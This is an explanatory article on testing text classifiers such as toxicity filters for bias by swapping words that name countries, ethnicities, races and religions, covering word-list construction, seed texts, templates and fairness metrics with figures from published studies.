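# Testing text classifiers for bias by swapping words for country, ethnicity, race and religion

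## What the test asks and how it works

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. A toxicity filter, for example, sorts online comments into toxic and non-toxic, so that a website can hide the toxic ones or send them to a moderator. One way to test a classifier for bias is to change only the word that names a group of people and check whether the output changes. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" differ in a single word, and neither is rude. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) ran both sentences through a toxicity classifier that they had trained on Wikipedia comments. It rated the first 98% likely to be toxic and the second 2%. It rated "Some people are Muslim" 46% likely to be toxic, "Some people are Jewish" 28% and "Some people are Christian" 4%.

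That classifier was a small neural network. Large language models can now do the same job, but they can have the same fault. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports a swap test on four current language models working as hate speech detectors. Changing only the group reversed the verdict on 10.5% of hateful sentence templates for the worst model (Hy4) and 0.9% for the best (MiniMax). Models can also flag harmless sentences. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), two of three small open models flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents.

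### Scores, thresholds and tokens

A classifier usually produces a score between 0 and 1 before it produces a label. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) point out in *Ex Machina* that the score's meaning depends on the training labels. If the model learned from the share of human raters who objected to each comment, the score predicts that share. If it learned only from the majority verdict, the score is the probability that a majority would object.

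The filter labels a text as toxic if its score is above a threshold that somebody has chosen. At a threshold of 0.5, it labels "Some people are gay" as toxic, which is a false positive because the text is harmless. (A false negative is a toxic text that the filter labels as harmless.) If a tester compares only labels, whether they find a bias can depend on the threshold. At 0.5, the filter labels the sentences about Muslims and Christians as harmless, so the tester sees no difference. At 0.4, it labels only the sentence about Muslims as toxic.

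A token is a unit of text that the classifier handles as one piece, here usually a word. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as religion, that should not affect the classifier's output without good reason. A sensitive token is a word or short phrase that names one value of a protected attribute, such as "Muslim" for religion or "Nigerian" for country. In *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested toxicity classifiers on four protected attributes: country, ethnicity, race and religion.

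### Where the fault comes from

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data. They worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, where early toxicity models had given unreasonably high scores to statements such as "I am a gay man". The team counted how often words for groups occurred in the toxic training comments and in the training comments as a whole. Some of the counts:

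| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6.0 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4.0 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 1.3 |
| islam | 0.1% | 0.08% | 1.3 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 0.9 |

In Dixon and colleagues' test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same proportion held in training, the figures for "gay" imply that more than half of the comments containing that word were toxic (0.096 × 3 ÷ 0.5 is about 0.58), so a rule that marked every such comment as toxic would have been right more often than wrong. For "muslim", the same calculation gives about one comment in five. The rule would usually have been wrong, but the word would still have helped predict toxicity, because comments containing it were about twice as likely to be toxic as comments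 overall.

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the labelled comments, so any clue that reduces errors gains weight. The networks could in principle have used the surrounding words to tell an insult from a statement of fact. But with so few harmless examples of the word, relying on the word alone added almost no errors in training. To check this explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumed harmless, that contained the over-represented words. False positive rates became more even across the words, though not fully. Adding the same number of randomly chosen passages had no such effect, which is good evidence that the imbalance was a large part of the cause.

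*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) lists three possible causes of the imbalance: the make-up of the online population that wrote the comments, the biases of the people who labelled them, and the way researchers picked comments for labelling.

### The two comment datasets

Much of the early work on toxicity filters rests on two collections of comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles and each other. Wulczyn and colleagues began with 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015, but only about 1% of a random sample were personal attacks, too few to train on. They therefore added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for such attacks, taking five from around the time of each block, and about 17% of these were attacks. At least ten crowd workers judged each comment. Their agreement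 was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is similar to other studies of abusive language, but it means that reasonable people disagree about many of the comments.

*Ex Machina* dealt with personal attacks. A related release, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, gives toxicity labels for more than 100,000 talk-page comments. Dixon and colleagues trained on 127,820 such comments, where "toxic" means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make a reader likely to leave the discussion. Fairness-testing researchers call this collection Wikipedia Comments.

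The other collection, Jigsaw Comments, comes from a competition that Jigsaw ran on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. It adds finer labels: severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity. Zhang and colleagues report about 313,000 comments. The copy in the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, is smaller, with 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments, because it omits test comments that the competition did not use for scoring. Garg and colleagues trained on the competition's roughly 160,000 training comments. Because the two collections share a source, finding a bias in both is weaker confirmation than finding it in comments from two unrelated websites.

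Jigsaw later ran a second competition, easily confused with the first, that used different data. This dataset, Civil Comments, came from about 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, according to TensorFlow. Borkan and colleagues introduced it as a test set of nearly two million comments, 450,000 of them labelled with the groups they mention. They used it to examine two models from Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring service. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) write in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service became the de facto standard for measuring toxicity in research. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

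### From counterfactual fairness to swapped words

The idea behind the swap predates its use on text. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) proposed that a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. Working out what the decision would have been requires a causal model, a set of equations for how a person's characteristics depend on one another. The calculation first infers the person's unobserved traits from the facts on record, then sets the protected attribute to another value, and then recomputes everything the change could affect, including the decision.

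Kusner and colleagues give the example of a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. If the insurer charges more for red cars, members of that group pay extra for a risk they do not pose, even though the pricing formula does not include race. The pricing is unfair under Kusner and colleagues' definition because changing a driver's race would change the likely colour of the car, and therefore the price.

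A simpler check changes only the protected attribute. In *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) call this causal fairness and note that it doesn't account for links between the attribute and other features. The insurer passes this check because the car stays red. Swapping words in a text is closer to this simpler check. If a comment about a Muslim neighbour also mentions the mosque, replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" leaves the mention of the mosque unchanged.

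Garg and colleagues gave the version for text. Let f(x) be the score of a text x, let Φ(x) be the set of counterfactual texts made from it, and let ε be the largest difference that the tester will tolerate. The classifier is counterfactually fair if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every x′ in Φ(x).

So far, Φ could be any way of rewriting a text. Counterfactual token fairness limits Φ to swapping words from a fixed list. For each pair of listed words, Φ replaces every occurrence of each with the other. A text with no listed words has no counterfactual texts, so it cannot fail the test.

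Suppose the word list is "Muslim", "Jewish" and "Christian", and the original text, or seed, is "Some people are Muslim". The two counterfactual texts are then "Some people are Jewish" and "Some people are Christian". With the scores given earlier, they differ from the seed by 0.46 − 0.28 = 0.18 and 0.46 − 0.04 = 0.42, respectively. The classifier fails on both pairs at ε = 0.1, but only on the pair with "Christian" at ε = 0.3. The definition does not set a value for ε, and Garg and colleagues mostly report an average difference instead, called the counterfactual token fairness gap.

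The swap changes who the text mentions, not who wrote it. The test works this way partly because whoever runs a comment filter often has no demographic information about the commenters. Swapping words also avoids a difficulty in Kusner and colleagues' approach. Many social scientists regard race as a social construction, bound up with much of a person's life, and doubt that one can sensibly imagine changing it alone. Replacing a word is well defined by comparison. However, the test can't detect bias against writers. A filter could score comments in a particular dialect too high and still pass, since no listed word would have changed. Even in first-person sentences such as "I am a Muslim", the swap alters only what the writer claims to be.

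A difference in score also does not by itself harm anyone. Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias, which is a property of the model, from unfairness, which depends on how people use it. Suppose a model scores every comment with the word "gay" above the threshold. A website that deletes such comments makes it harder to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead review all comments before publication, highest scores first, those comments may appear earlier than the rest, which puts everyone else at a disadvantage. If the site publishes each reviewed batch at once, there may be no unfair effect on authors.

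### How this differs from group fairness

The pairwise test belongs to the family of individual fairness, which asks for similar treatment of similar cases. Group fairness compares statistics between whole groups. The group measure that matters most for text filters is equality of odds, or equalized odds, from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires the prediction Ŷ to be independent of the protected attribute A once the true label Y is given:

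P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = y) is the same for every group a, for y = 0 and for y = 1.

If 1 stands for toxic, the case y = 0 means that the false positive rate is equal across groups, so the filter labels harmless comments that mention Muslims as toxic as often as it does harmless comments that mention Christians. The case y = 1 means that the filter catches the same share of the toxic comments about each group. Hardt and colleagues had decisions about people in mind, such as loans. Dixon and colleagues applied the measure to text by grouping comments by the words they contain.

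A classifier can meet either requirement and fail the other. For example, it might wrongly flag 50 of 1,000 harmless comments that mention Muslims and 50 of 1,000 that mention Christians. The false positive rates are equal at 5%, but every one of those 100 comments might have passed as harmless with the other group's word in it. Conversely, a filter might ignore the group word but mistake debates about halal slaughter for abuse. Swapping the word would never change its output, but its false positive rate would be higher for comments about Muslims because those are the comments that discuss halal slaughter.

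The two also require different information. Equality of odds requires a correct label for every comment, and Borkan and colleagues caution that assuming the labels are reliable is a significant assumption. The pairwise test requires only a judgement that both texts deserve the same label, which is true for most pairs of harmless sentences but not for all pairs. Group statistics alone are also not enough to judge fairness. Hardt and colleagues proved that two situations can agree in all the statistics such measures use and still differ in whether the use of the attribute seems fair.

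### The steps in order

In its simplest form the test tries every listed replacement in a seed and looks for a label flip, a pair whose two texts get different labels. Zhang and colleagues call a text with at least one such flip a discriminatory sample. A full test runs as follows:

1. List the sensitive tokens for each protected attribute.
2. Collect seeds, texts that contain at least one of them.
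3. Make counterfactual texts by replacing the token with others of the same attribute.
4. Set aside the pairs that should not get the same answer.
5. Run the classifier on both texts of each remaining pair and compare the scores and the labels.
6. Change other words in the seeds to search for further failures.
7. Repair the classifier and test it again, including on tokens that played no part in the repair.
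8. Decide what the result says about the classifier in actual use.

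## Choosing the sensitive tokens

The tester first lists the words to swap. The test cannot detect biased treatment of a group that the list leaves out. Published lists range from 48 terms to more than 15,000, and they differ in which terms they classify as races, religions or nationalities.

### The lists in use

Much of the work on toxicity filters uses 50 identity terms that Dixon and colleagues drew up to test their models. The list is a public text file, adjectives_people.txt, and *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) gives its location. Garg and colleagues used all 50 terms, which include 47 single words and three two-word phrases.

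Zhang and Wang (2022), in *TESTSGD*, worked with a 48-term version. TestSGD is a tool that looks for groups on which a model's predictions differ from its predictions for everyone else. To use it on text, they sorted the terms into four attributes: gender (14 terms, including those for sexual orientation), race (17), religion (nine) and age (eight). The terms for race and religion are:

- Race: African, African American, American, Asian, black, Canadian, Chinese, European, Hispanic, Indian, Japanese, Latina, Latino, Latinx, Mexican, Middle Eastern, white
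- Religion: atheist, Buddhist, Catholic, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Protestant, Sikh, Taoist

Zhang and colleagues wrote separate lists for country, ethnicity, race and religion. They published all four with their code, but their paper gives the size of only the country list, which has 160 values. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (Lohia, 2022) also specifies which words may replace each word. Its lists have nine words for race, 222 for nationality and 54 for religion, and there are also lists for age, disability and gender.

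Two other lists are much broader. *I'm sorry to hear that* (Smith, Hall and colleagues, 2022) presented HolisticBias, which has nearly 600 terms across 13 demographic axes and was made because existing datasets covered too few kinds of group. *TIDE* (2023) introduced TIDAL, a lexicon of 15,123 identity terms with context for telling their senses apart.

| List | Size | Attributes | Origin and example words |
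|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues | 50 | Several, in one undivided list | The researchers' own selection: "gay", "straight", "Muslim", "Christian" |
| TestSGD (Zhang and Wang) | 48 | Gender 14, race 17, religion 9, age 8 | A version of the list above: "Mexican" (race), "Jewish" (religion) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 160 for country | Country, ethnicity, race, religion | By hand: "African", "Latino" (both ethnicity) |
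| Lohia | Race 9, nationality 222, religion 54 | These three, plus age, disability and gender | Dataset categories, Wikipedia and religious books: "caucasian", "British", "mosque" |
| HolisticBias (Smith and colleagues) | Nearly 600 | 13 demographic axes | Terms that groups use for themselves |
| TIDAL (*TIDE*) | 15,123 | Three demographic categories | A lexicon that pairs terms with context for their senses |

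### How to build a list

The simplest way to choose sensitive tokens is to list them by hand. Zhang and colleagues call this a manageable one-time effort, since other testers can reuse the list, but concede that it is nearly impossible to include every sensitive token. Sexism, for example, can involve "he" and "she" or "actor" and "actress" as well as "male" and "female".

A list written by hand also depends on which groups its authors think of. The only nationalities in the 48-term list are American, Canadian, Mexican, Chinese, Indian and Japanese. Researchers at Meta AI consulted experts and members of the groups concerned when compiling HolisticBias, to get beyond their own vocabulary. Meta AI describes the result as terms people use to identify themselves, "rather than just common dictionary terms". It also invites additions, which matters because the accepted names for groups change.

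Another way is to take the words from an existing source. Lohia's nine race words come from the categories in two American datasets, one drawn from the 1994 census and the other about criminal reoffending. Two of the nine, "asian-pac-islander" and "amer-indian-eskimo", are data-table codes that hardly anybody would type in a comment. They will almost never appear in a seed, and as replacements they produce sentences unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

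For religion, Lohia took the 100 most frequent words from a collection of five books (the King James Bible, the Quran, the Book of Mormon, *The Gospel of Buddha* and the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius) and cut them down to 54. Some words in the final list must have been added by hand, because it includes the names of Sikh and Hindu scriptures, which are not among the five books. Only seven words name followers of a religion or atheists. The rest are words for places of worship, writings, holy places, gods and other figures, along with "holy" and "unholy".

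Some of these extra words are useful. With "church" and "mosque" on the list, a tester who changes a believer's religion can also change the place of worship. Others do not test for bias against a religious group. The only permitted replacement for "god", "lord" or "allah" is "devil", and a classifier whose output changes when "God bless you" becomes "Devil bless you" has not shown bias for or against any religion. "Peter" and "John" are on the list as biblical figures, so a complaint about an editor called John can become a complaint about Buddha. Lohia's disability list, which relies on antonyms, has the same weakness. It pairs "police" with "civilian" and "drugs" with "diseases".

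A third method uses a knowledge graph, a network of words joined by labelled links. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, built one for their testing tool, ExpGA, in four steps:

1. They chose the protected attributes, following earlier work.
2. They linked words to the attributes by hand, using types of link from ConceptNet, a public multilingual knowledge graph. The types include "IsA", "RelatedTo" and "DistinctFrom". "America", for example, has an "IsA" link to "country".
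3. They widened the graph with GloVe, which represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. A new word joined the graph if its similarity to a word already there exceeded 0.7.
4. They counted a word as sensitive if a path led from it to a protected attribute.

Using a graph of linked words to choose sensitive tokens can find words that a person would not think of, but it also picks up words that do not belong. Fan and colleagues give the example of a film review that calls a director "a master of pace". Their graph links "master" to "person" and "person" to gender, so "master" counts as a sensitive token for gender. Lohia's gender list pairs "master" with "mistress", but swapping them here gives "a mistress of pace", which changes more than the gender.

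Choosing words by similarity has a related problem, because words can occur in similar contexts without naming similar things. The ten near-synonyms that Zhang and colleagues' tool retrieved for "Jews" include "Christians", "Muslims" and "Arabs", but also "Nazis". Raising the threshold above 0.7 would keep out more of the wrong words, but also some names of rarer groups. Either way, somebody needs to read the list before using it, because missing words leave faults undetected and wrong words can produce failures that have nothing to do with bias.

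### Where one attribute ends and the next begins

Country, ethnicity, race and religion overlap, and the word lists separate them differently. TestSGD has no attribute for country or ethnicity, so all six of its nationalities are under race. Lohia has separate lists for race and nationality, but the published table of race words also includes "British", "Chinese" and "Americans". Only "Asian", "black", "Hispanic" and "white" are in both TestSGD's race list and Lohia's list of nine race words, so two tests of "racial bias" that used these lists would test largely different things.

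Whether a word is listed under ethnicity or country affects the results because attributes have different failure rates. Zhang and colleagues tested four toxicity classifiers, and in all four, more seeds flipped for ethnicity than for country. The largest difference was in a network trained on Wikipedia Comments, where 117 of 1,000 seeds flipped for ethnicity and 31 of 1,000 for country. The two attributes had different seeds, so the words may not explain the whole difference. Still, moving "Chinese" from one list to the other would count its failures under a different attribute. It would also change which words replace it, which might be "Latino" if "Chinese" is listed as an ethnicity and "Canadian" if it is listed as a nationality.

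"Jewish" is the hardest case, since it can refer to a religion, an ethnicity or both. TestSGD puts it under religion. In Zhang and colleagues' worked example, the protected attribute is ethnicity and the comment mentions both "Jews" and "African Americans". The tool treats "African" as a sensitive token and replaces it with other ethnicities such as "Latino", but it treats "Jews" as an ordinary word.

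Swapping "African" did not flip the label at first, so the tool looked for a failure in a similar text by changing a word it treated as ordinary. It replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies". Swapping "African" in the new text did flip the label, and the tool recorded a discriminatory sample. But the supposedly neutral edit had replaced one ethnic group with another, using a name for Roma people that many of them consider a slur.

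One remedy is to put an ambiguous word on both lists and report the two results separately. The tester would replace "Jewish" with "Muslim" or "Hindu" in the religion test, and with "Arab" or "Kurdish" in the ethnicity test. Another is to merge country and ethnicity into one attribute, which avoids arbitrary decisions but makes it harder to tell what kind of bias a failure shows. In either case, readers need the list because they cannot tell from an attribute's name which words the tester swapped.

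### Which forms of a word to include

The terms in the 48-term list are mostly adjectives. If the program matches whole words only, "muslim" will find "a Muslim neighbour" but not "Muslims" or "Islam". A fuller list has several forms for each group, lined up so that each form gives way to its counterpart:

| Country or religion | Adjective | Plural noun |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Nigerian | Nigerians |
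| France | French | the French |
| Islam | Muslim, Islamic | Muslims |
| Judaism | Jewish | Jews |
| Christianity | Christian | Christians |

Lohia's nationality list mixes adjectives with plural nouns, so replacing "British" with "Canadians" can turn "the British weather" into "the Canadians weather". Lohia used a grammar checker and language models to remove unrealistic sentences, but a list that matched each word with others of the same grammatical form would avoid many of them.

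The forms also differ in meaning. "Nigeria is corrupt" criticizes a state, while "Nigerians are corrupt" insults a people. A good filter might reasonably score them differently, so a list of only country names is a poor test of how the filter handles comments about people.

A model may also learn different associations for different forms of a term. In Dixon and colleagues' word counts, "muslim" had a stronger link to toxic comments than "islam" did, so a model trained on those comments would be more likely to associate "muslim" with toxicity. A test that used only "islam" might therefore miss some of the model's bias.

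The 48-term list includes "African American" as well as "African" and "American". A program that looks for single words first can turn "African American" into "Latino American" or "African Canadian" instead of replacing the whole phrase. Looking for the longest match first prevents this. Garg and colleagues replaced single words with two-word phrases but not the other way round, so a comment containing "African American" could not serve as a seed for replacing that phrase.

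### Slurs, majority groups and rare groups

Even a random choice of words from the same list can change the result considerably. Garg and colleagues randomly divided 47 single words into 35 for training and 12 to hold out. Before any repair, their model's counterfactual token fairness gap on short harmless comments was 0.140 with the training words and 0.091 with the held-out words. On toxic comments, the gaps were 0.241 and 0.071. Part of the difference may come from the comments, since different words occur in different comments. But a tester who used only the held-out words would have thought the model much less biased.

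Slurs do not belong on the same list as neutral group names. Replacing "Muslim" with a slur makes a harmless sentence offensive, so the score ought to rise. The 48-term list contains no outright racial or religious slurs, but Lohia's race list allows "oriental" as a replacement for "black" or "white", and many people find that word offensive when applied to a person. If the label flips after that swap, the cause may be the word's tone rather than the group it names.

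*Unintended Machine Learning Biases as Social Barriers for Persons with Disabilities* (2019) divides its list of phrases for disabled people into recommended phrases, such as "a blind person", and non-recommended ones, such as "a sight-deficient person". A tester can then compare groups using only recommended phrases, and separately measure how much an offensive phrase changes the score for the same group.

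If the list leaves out slurs and uses only neutral names, however, the test would not show whether a filter catches insults against one group but misses equivalent insults against another. A separate test that swaps one slur for another could show this, provided that people familiar with the words judge them to be about equally offensive.

**Majority groups.** Some of the largest differences appear only when the list includes majority groups. Garg and colleagues' model gives "Some people are Muslim" a toxicity score of 0.46, compared with 0.28 for "Jewish" and 0.04 for "Christian". If the list contains only "Muslim" and "Jewish", a filter with a threshold of 0.25 labels both sentences as toxic, so no label flips and the filter passes the test. With "Christian" added, swapping it with either of the other words flips the label, and the average difference between pairs rises from 0.18 to 0.28.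 For the same reason, the disability list includes phrases for people without disabilities.

The 48-term list has no word for Hindus, Arabs or Roma people, so a filter could label every sentence about Hindus as toxic and still pass a test based on the list. It also has no term for any nationality in Africa, South America or Europe, and "African" and "European" are poor substitutes. A list of 160 countries leaves out at least 33 of the 193 United Nations member states.

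Testers sometimes shorten a list further for statistical reasons. To have enough comments to measure accuracy for each word, Khani and Liang kept only the 17 of 50 terms that occurred at least 30 times in toxic comments and at least 30 times in non-toxic ones. The share of toxic comments that their model caught differed by as much as 70.1 percentage points between words. But a minimum count removes the groups that the model has had the least chance to learn about. A swap test does not need a minimum count, since a tester can put a rare name into a comment that was originally about another group.

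A classifier can also pass the test on rare names for a technical reason. Zhang and colleagues represented words with GloVe vectors and gave every word outside the GloVe vocabulary the same vector, the average of all the others. If two group names are both outside the vocabulary, swapping them leaves the classifier's input unchanged, so its score cannot change. This would not happen often with a vocabulary of 400,000 words, and large language models avoid it by splitting unfamiliar words into smaller pieces. For older classifiers, it is worth checking that each word on the list has its own vector.

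Longer lists reduce these gaps. *TIDE* reports that its lexicon and methods uncovered additional disparities. However, a longer list also gives each seed more chances to flip, so failure rates from lists of different lengths are not directly comparable.

### Swapping within an attribute or across attributes

Garg and colleagues allowed any term to replace any other, so "Muslim" could become "Jewish", "gay" or "elderly". Zhang and colleagues replaced a token only with others of the same attribute. The 48 terms form 1,128 pairs, but only 291, about a quarter, are within one of TestSGD's four attributes, so a tester who allows all swaps mostly compares different kinds of group.

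The choice of sensitive tokens can change both the size of the result and its meaning. For the seed "Some people are Muslim", the average difference from "Jewish" and "Christian" is 0.30. Adding "gay" (scored 0.98) and "straight" (scored 0.02) to the comparison raises the average to 0.39. The increase comes from the model's extreme scores for words about sexual orientation, but it appears in the result for a sentence about religion.

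Swaps across attributes also produce more nonsense. "The Canadian government" can become "the teenage government", and a change in score may then reflect only how strange the phrase is.

Swaps within an attribute miss a bias that affects all of the attribute's values equally. Suppose a filter gives every sentence about religion a score of 0.6 and every sentence about nationality a score of 0.1. Replacing "Muslim" with "Christian" or "Hindu" doesn't change the score, so the filter passes the test for religion even though it labels any mention of a faith as toxic. Replacing "Muslim" with "Canadian" would reveal the problem. It is probably best to use swaps within each attribute for the main result and to report swaps across attributes separately, using only sentences in which both words make sense.

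### Lists in other languages

Most of these lists are in English, and translating them word for word loses information, including inflected forms. The English adjective "Jewish" has one form, but the German *jüdisch* has six, depending on case, gender and number. A list with only the dictionary form would miss most occurrences in ordinary sentences. In many languages the tester must also decide whether to include both masculine and feminine nouns, such as *musulman* and *musulmane* in French.

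Translation can also change which attribute a word refers to. English uses "Russian" for both an ethnicity and a nationality, whereas Russian distinguishes *russkiy*, an ethnic Russian, from *rossiyanin*, a citizen of Russia. A translator who chooses one of them also chooses which attribute to test, perhaps without noticing. In Spanish, *hindú* can mean either a Hindu or a person from India, so a word that refers only to religion in English can refer to religion or nationality in Spanish.

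A neutral word can become a slur when translated. Many Roma people in Spain call themselves *gitanos*, while the German word *Zigeuner* is widely regarded as a slur. If a translator renders *gitanos* as *Zigeuner*, the German test will mix a slur with neutral names, and its results will not be comparable with the Spanish ones.

Translation also carries over the original list's choice of groups. The 48-term list has four words for Hispanic and Latin American people but none for Dalits, who are at the bottom of the Hindu caste system. Even a perfect Hindi translation would leave out one of the main targets of abuse in India. For a new language, it is better to start with the groups that people insult in that language and ask speakers from those groups what they call themselves. An English list is then useful for finding groups that were missed.

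## Selecting the seed texts

Once the word list is ready, the tester needs seed texts in which to swap the words. Each seed must contain at least one sensitive token. The tester should also know each seed's true label (whether people judge it toxic or harmless) to report results for toxic and harmless seeds separately.

The seeds determine which texts the result applies to. A flip rate is a share of the seeds, so a rate from Wikipedia talk pages describes talk-page comments and may be wrong for a football forum. The counterfactual token fairness gap of Garg and colleagues' model varied with the texts, even with the same 35 sensitive tokens. For short forum comments, the gap was 0.140 on harmless ones and 0.241 on toxic ones. For sentences made from templates, it was 0.180 on harmless ones and 0.061 on toxic ones.

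### Templates

A template is a sentence with slots, such as "NAME is a ADJECTIVE". The tester puts each sensitive token in turn into one slot and fills any other slots with first names or ordinary adjectives. Whether the sentence is toxic depends only on its fixed part and the ordinary adjectives. The tester therefore knows the true label without hiring raters, and the two texts in a pair should get the same answer. Templates also give every group the same number of seeds, including groups that real commenters rarely mention.

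The main drawback of template sentences is that they are short and simple, and come in few kinds. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, used a set of about 75,700 toxicity test sentences, but some 72,000 came from a single template, so the set was large mainly because it tried many words. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, add that template sentences often look quite different from the texts the classifier will have to sort.

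Classifiers can react to that difference. *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024) tested the hate speech detector HateBERT on HateCheck, a well-known set built mostly from templates, and on sentences that a language model had written for the same purposes. HateBERT's average score for non-hateful sentences was 0.633 on HateCheck and 0.356 on the model-written set, so a tester who used only the templates would expect far more false alarms than one who used the model-written sentences.

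Which of two models is fairer can depend on whether they are tested on templates or real texts. When Garg and colleagues retrained their model with counterfactual copies of the training comments, its gap fell from 0.140 to 0.127 on harmless forum comments but rose from 0.180 to 0.226 on harmless template sentences. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) similarly reports that models retrained in this way were fairer than the original on non-toxic texts, but on template sentences they matched it for age and did worse in the other six categories, including nationality and religion.

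### How much the wording of a template matters

Seshadri and colleagues asked whether a template's exact wording affects the bias that a test measures. They took five toxicity templates and wrote 43 variants by hand, for example changing "is a" to "can be described as a", and a small group of language-processing experts reviewed the changes. They then tested a model trained on Wikipedia comments. For each group they took the difference between its false positive rate and the overall rate, ignoring the sign, and added up the differences:

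Σ |FPR − FPRᵢ|, where i runs over the groups.

With the new wording, this false-positive total fell by 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78. The same total for false negatives rose by 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. False-positive totals also varied greatly among the original templates, from 1.96 to 19.2. These totals measure group fairness, but swap tests use the same kind of sentences.

Researchers tested sentiment classifiers, which sort texts into positive and negative, by comparing sentences about men and women. Rewording the templates changed the finding about bias for 13 of 40. A statistically significant bias disappeared in nine, appeared in three and reversed direction in one.

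In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) paraphrased and resampled two social bias benchmarks. Even these shallow changes altered the models' scores and ranking, so a company that chose the "least biased" model might have chosen another if the sentences had been worded differently.

Later work mostly finds that wording affects the size of a bias more than its direction:

- *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examines how far apart a language model's internal representations of two groups lie. After a second model had paraphrased the template sentences into more natural ones, the separation was roughly half as large, but it was still easy to detect.
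- *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests reward models, which score chatbots' answers during training, under a second template. On one ethics test the five models' scores went from 0.417–0.585 to 0.693–0.787. Their bias scores for gender, profession and race nevertheless kept the same sign wherever they differed from zero.
- *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) checks whether GPT-6 Luna seemed unbiased about places only because its developer had tuned it to a published wording. Four rewordings gave no sign of that. But when the rating scale ran backwards, the model refused to rate the intelligence of people at given coordinates 61% of the time, up from 10%.

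A model may react to almost any change of wording, and a tester can mistake this for bias. *Compared to What?* (2026) revisits a study in which a model's medical answers seemed to depend on the patient's demographic group and on the style of the text. After accounting for how much the answers changed under edits that kept the meaning, it found that only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about six at the conventional 5% threshold. The same method still found a clear gender bias in a classifier of occupational biographies, so it doesn't erase every effect.

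A tester who uses templates should therefore write several wordings of each and report how much the results vary between them. Treating each template, rather than each sentence, as the unit of evidence also helps. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) leaves out each template in turn and recalculates the result, which shows whether a single template is responsible for it. It also draws many random samples of whole templates, with repeats allowed, to see how much the result varies.

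Automatically generated variants still depend on the original templates. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) expanded 15 templates into 37,000 test cases by changing the attributes of the people described, then used the first 7,000. If the cases were stored in template order, those 7,000 may come from only some of the templates. A random sample would have avoided that risk. *GenFair*'s tests found faults in GPT-4.0's replies at a rate of 0.73, compared with 0.54 for plain templates on the same model.

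### Every real text with a sensitive token

The most direct alternative is to search a collection of real texts for the words on the list and use every text that contains one. Zhang and colleagues did this, with a cap of 1,000 seeds per attribute to save time. They reached the cap for all four attributes in Jigsaw Comments and for country and ethnicity in Wikipedia Comments, where they had only 450 seeds for race and 358 for religion.

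Real texts have the length, topics and spelling of the comments that a filter must handle, so the share that flips helps indicate how the filter would behave in use. Without any further search, between 3.1% and 11.7% of the Wikipedia seeds flipped, depending on the attribute and the network, and between 2.2% and 6.6% of the Jigsaw seeds. Some of these figures are imprecise because the samples are small. For example, 29 of the 358 religion seeds (8.1%) flipped in one Wikipedia network and 19 (5.3%) in the other, each with a margin of error of two to three percentage points.

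The groups that commenters mention most also dominate the seeds, so the overall rate mostly reflects how the classifier treats those groups. Some seeds are not about people, because a search for "black" or "white" also finds comments about black holes and white wine.

To apply the cap, the tester should pick texts at random, because the first 1,000 in a file may come from the same few months or discussions and not represent the whole file. The tester should also say which part of the collection the texts come from. Dixon and colleagues' counts imply that about 900 of their 127,820 Wikipedia training comments contain "white". Zhang and colleagues had only 450 race seeds, so they seem to have either searched only part of the collection or used a narrow list of race words.

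A keyword search misses comments that refer to a group indirectly. Fryer and colleagues instead started from Civil Comments texts that human raters had marked as mentioning Muslims, Jews, transgender people or other sexual minorities. These can include a comment about headscarves that never names a religion. Such a comment has no listed word to swap, but it can still be used if someone rewrites the text.

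### Short texts, with toxic and harmless ones apart

Garg and colleagues limited their real texts to comments of at most ten tokens, because a short text is less likely to contain other references to the group that no longer fit after the swap. They reported results for harmless and toxic comments separately, because a swap in a toxic comment more often changes the correct label.

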